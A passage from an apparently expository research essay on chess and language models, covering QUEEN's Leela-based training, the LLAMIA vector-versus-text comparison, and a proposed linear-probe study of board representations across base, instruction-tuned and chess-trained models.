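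The comparison with Leela leaves open whether language models can form a useful representation of the board from text. Leela's activations contain much more than the position of the pieces, including information about strong moves and the likely result of the game, and the text version lacked the 470 million trained weights in the connections. A fairer test of the format would keep the connections but replace Leela with a network that only encodes which piece is on each square.

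When Bhaskar and colleagues gave the system access to Leela's activations but skipped the training questions, it avoided a serious first mistake in only 1.3% of the puzzles.

*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) compares the two formats more closely. Its system, LLAMIA, passes a chess program's output to a language model as vectors, and an otherwise identical version passes the output as text. The text version did worse across six chess tasks, and its reward did not improve during training on two of them, writing commentary and judging how interesting a puzzle is. Putting the output into words evidently loses some useful information. The experiment concerns what a chess program can pass to a language model, so it doesn't show what the language model represents when it reads a position without the program's help.

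After seven more rounds of training, which also changed SmolLM3's weights, QUEEN reached an estimated rating of 2697. Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether it was just copying Leela's preferred move and explaining it afterwards. They chose 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal strength. QUEEN's choice differed from Leela's in 53.8% of them, which they take as a sign that QUEEN does more than copy. However, an imprecise copy would also disagree often in these positions, because small errors can reorder moves that are almost equally good.

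QUEEN's explanations were less reliable than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol rated them 2.76 out of 5 for correct use of chess concepts, compared with 3.61 for its own explanations. A model may overrate its own writing, but Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that QUEEN sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board.

### The comparison still needed

The most useful next experiment would be to train the same probes on three versions of one model: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and a version with further chess training. Suitable models already exist. Tang notes that the chess model C1-4B's developers started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and trained it first on Lichess puzzles, then with rewards for finding Stockfish's best move. Qwen has also released a base model of this size.

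All three versions should receive the same text, ending where the model would begin its answer. A game record in PGN would be the best main test because, as Karvonen points out, the board is not a linear function of the moves, so the network has to compute the board before a linear probe can read it. A FEN string already lists the pieces, but it would still be worth testing because training on positions in FEN might improve how C1-4B reads that format without improving its ability to follow a game.

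A chat could also supply the moves one at a time. *ChessArena* (2025) has a "blindfold" format in which the model never receives the position and has to reconstruct it from the conversation. To compare the three versions, the researcher would need to fix both players' moves in advance, because otherwise each model would play a different game.

Larger activations need larger probes. In Qwen3-14B, for example, each activation has 5,120 numbers, so a set of probes for all 64 squares would have about 4.3 million weights, ten times as many as for Karvonen's models. If trained on too few positions, such probes could fit chance patterns in the data. For Othello, Nanda and colleagues found that probes stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples, but the larger chess probes would probably need more. Labelling more positions takes little compute, so most of the added compute would go to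 running the language model on them.

The results would be easiest to interpret alongside each version's share of legal moves, measured without written reasoning. If the instruction-tuned model made fewer legal moves than the base model but probes on both were equally accurate, the tuning would have changed how the model uses the board, or how it writes its answer, more than what it represents. If probes were accurate only on C1-4B, after allowing for an untrained network and for pieces on their starting squares, its chess training would be the likely source of its board representation.

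The researcher should also test each probe on the other two versions without retraining. If a probe trained on the base model still worked on C1-4B, that would show that both models represent the pieces along similar directions. If it failed but a probe trained on C1-4B succeeded, C1-4B would still represent the pieces, but in a different form. Deleting pieces from the internal board, with a neighbouring square as a control, would then show which versions use that board to choose their moves.

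A version of the experiment that takes fewer resources could use the models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). These models go through the usual training stages, first on human games, then on written-out reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles, but their entire vocabulary is 81 chess tokens. Probes at each stage could show how fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model's existing representation of the board. Showing what a model learns about chess from ordinary text would require probes on a general base model.
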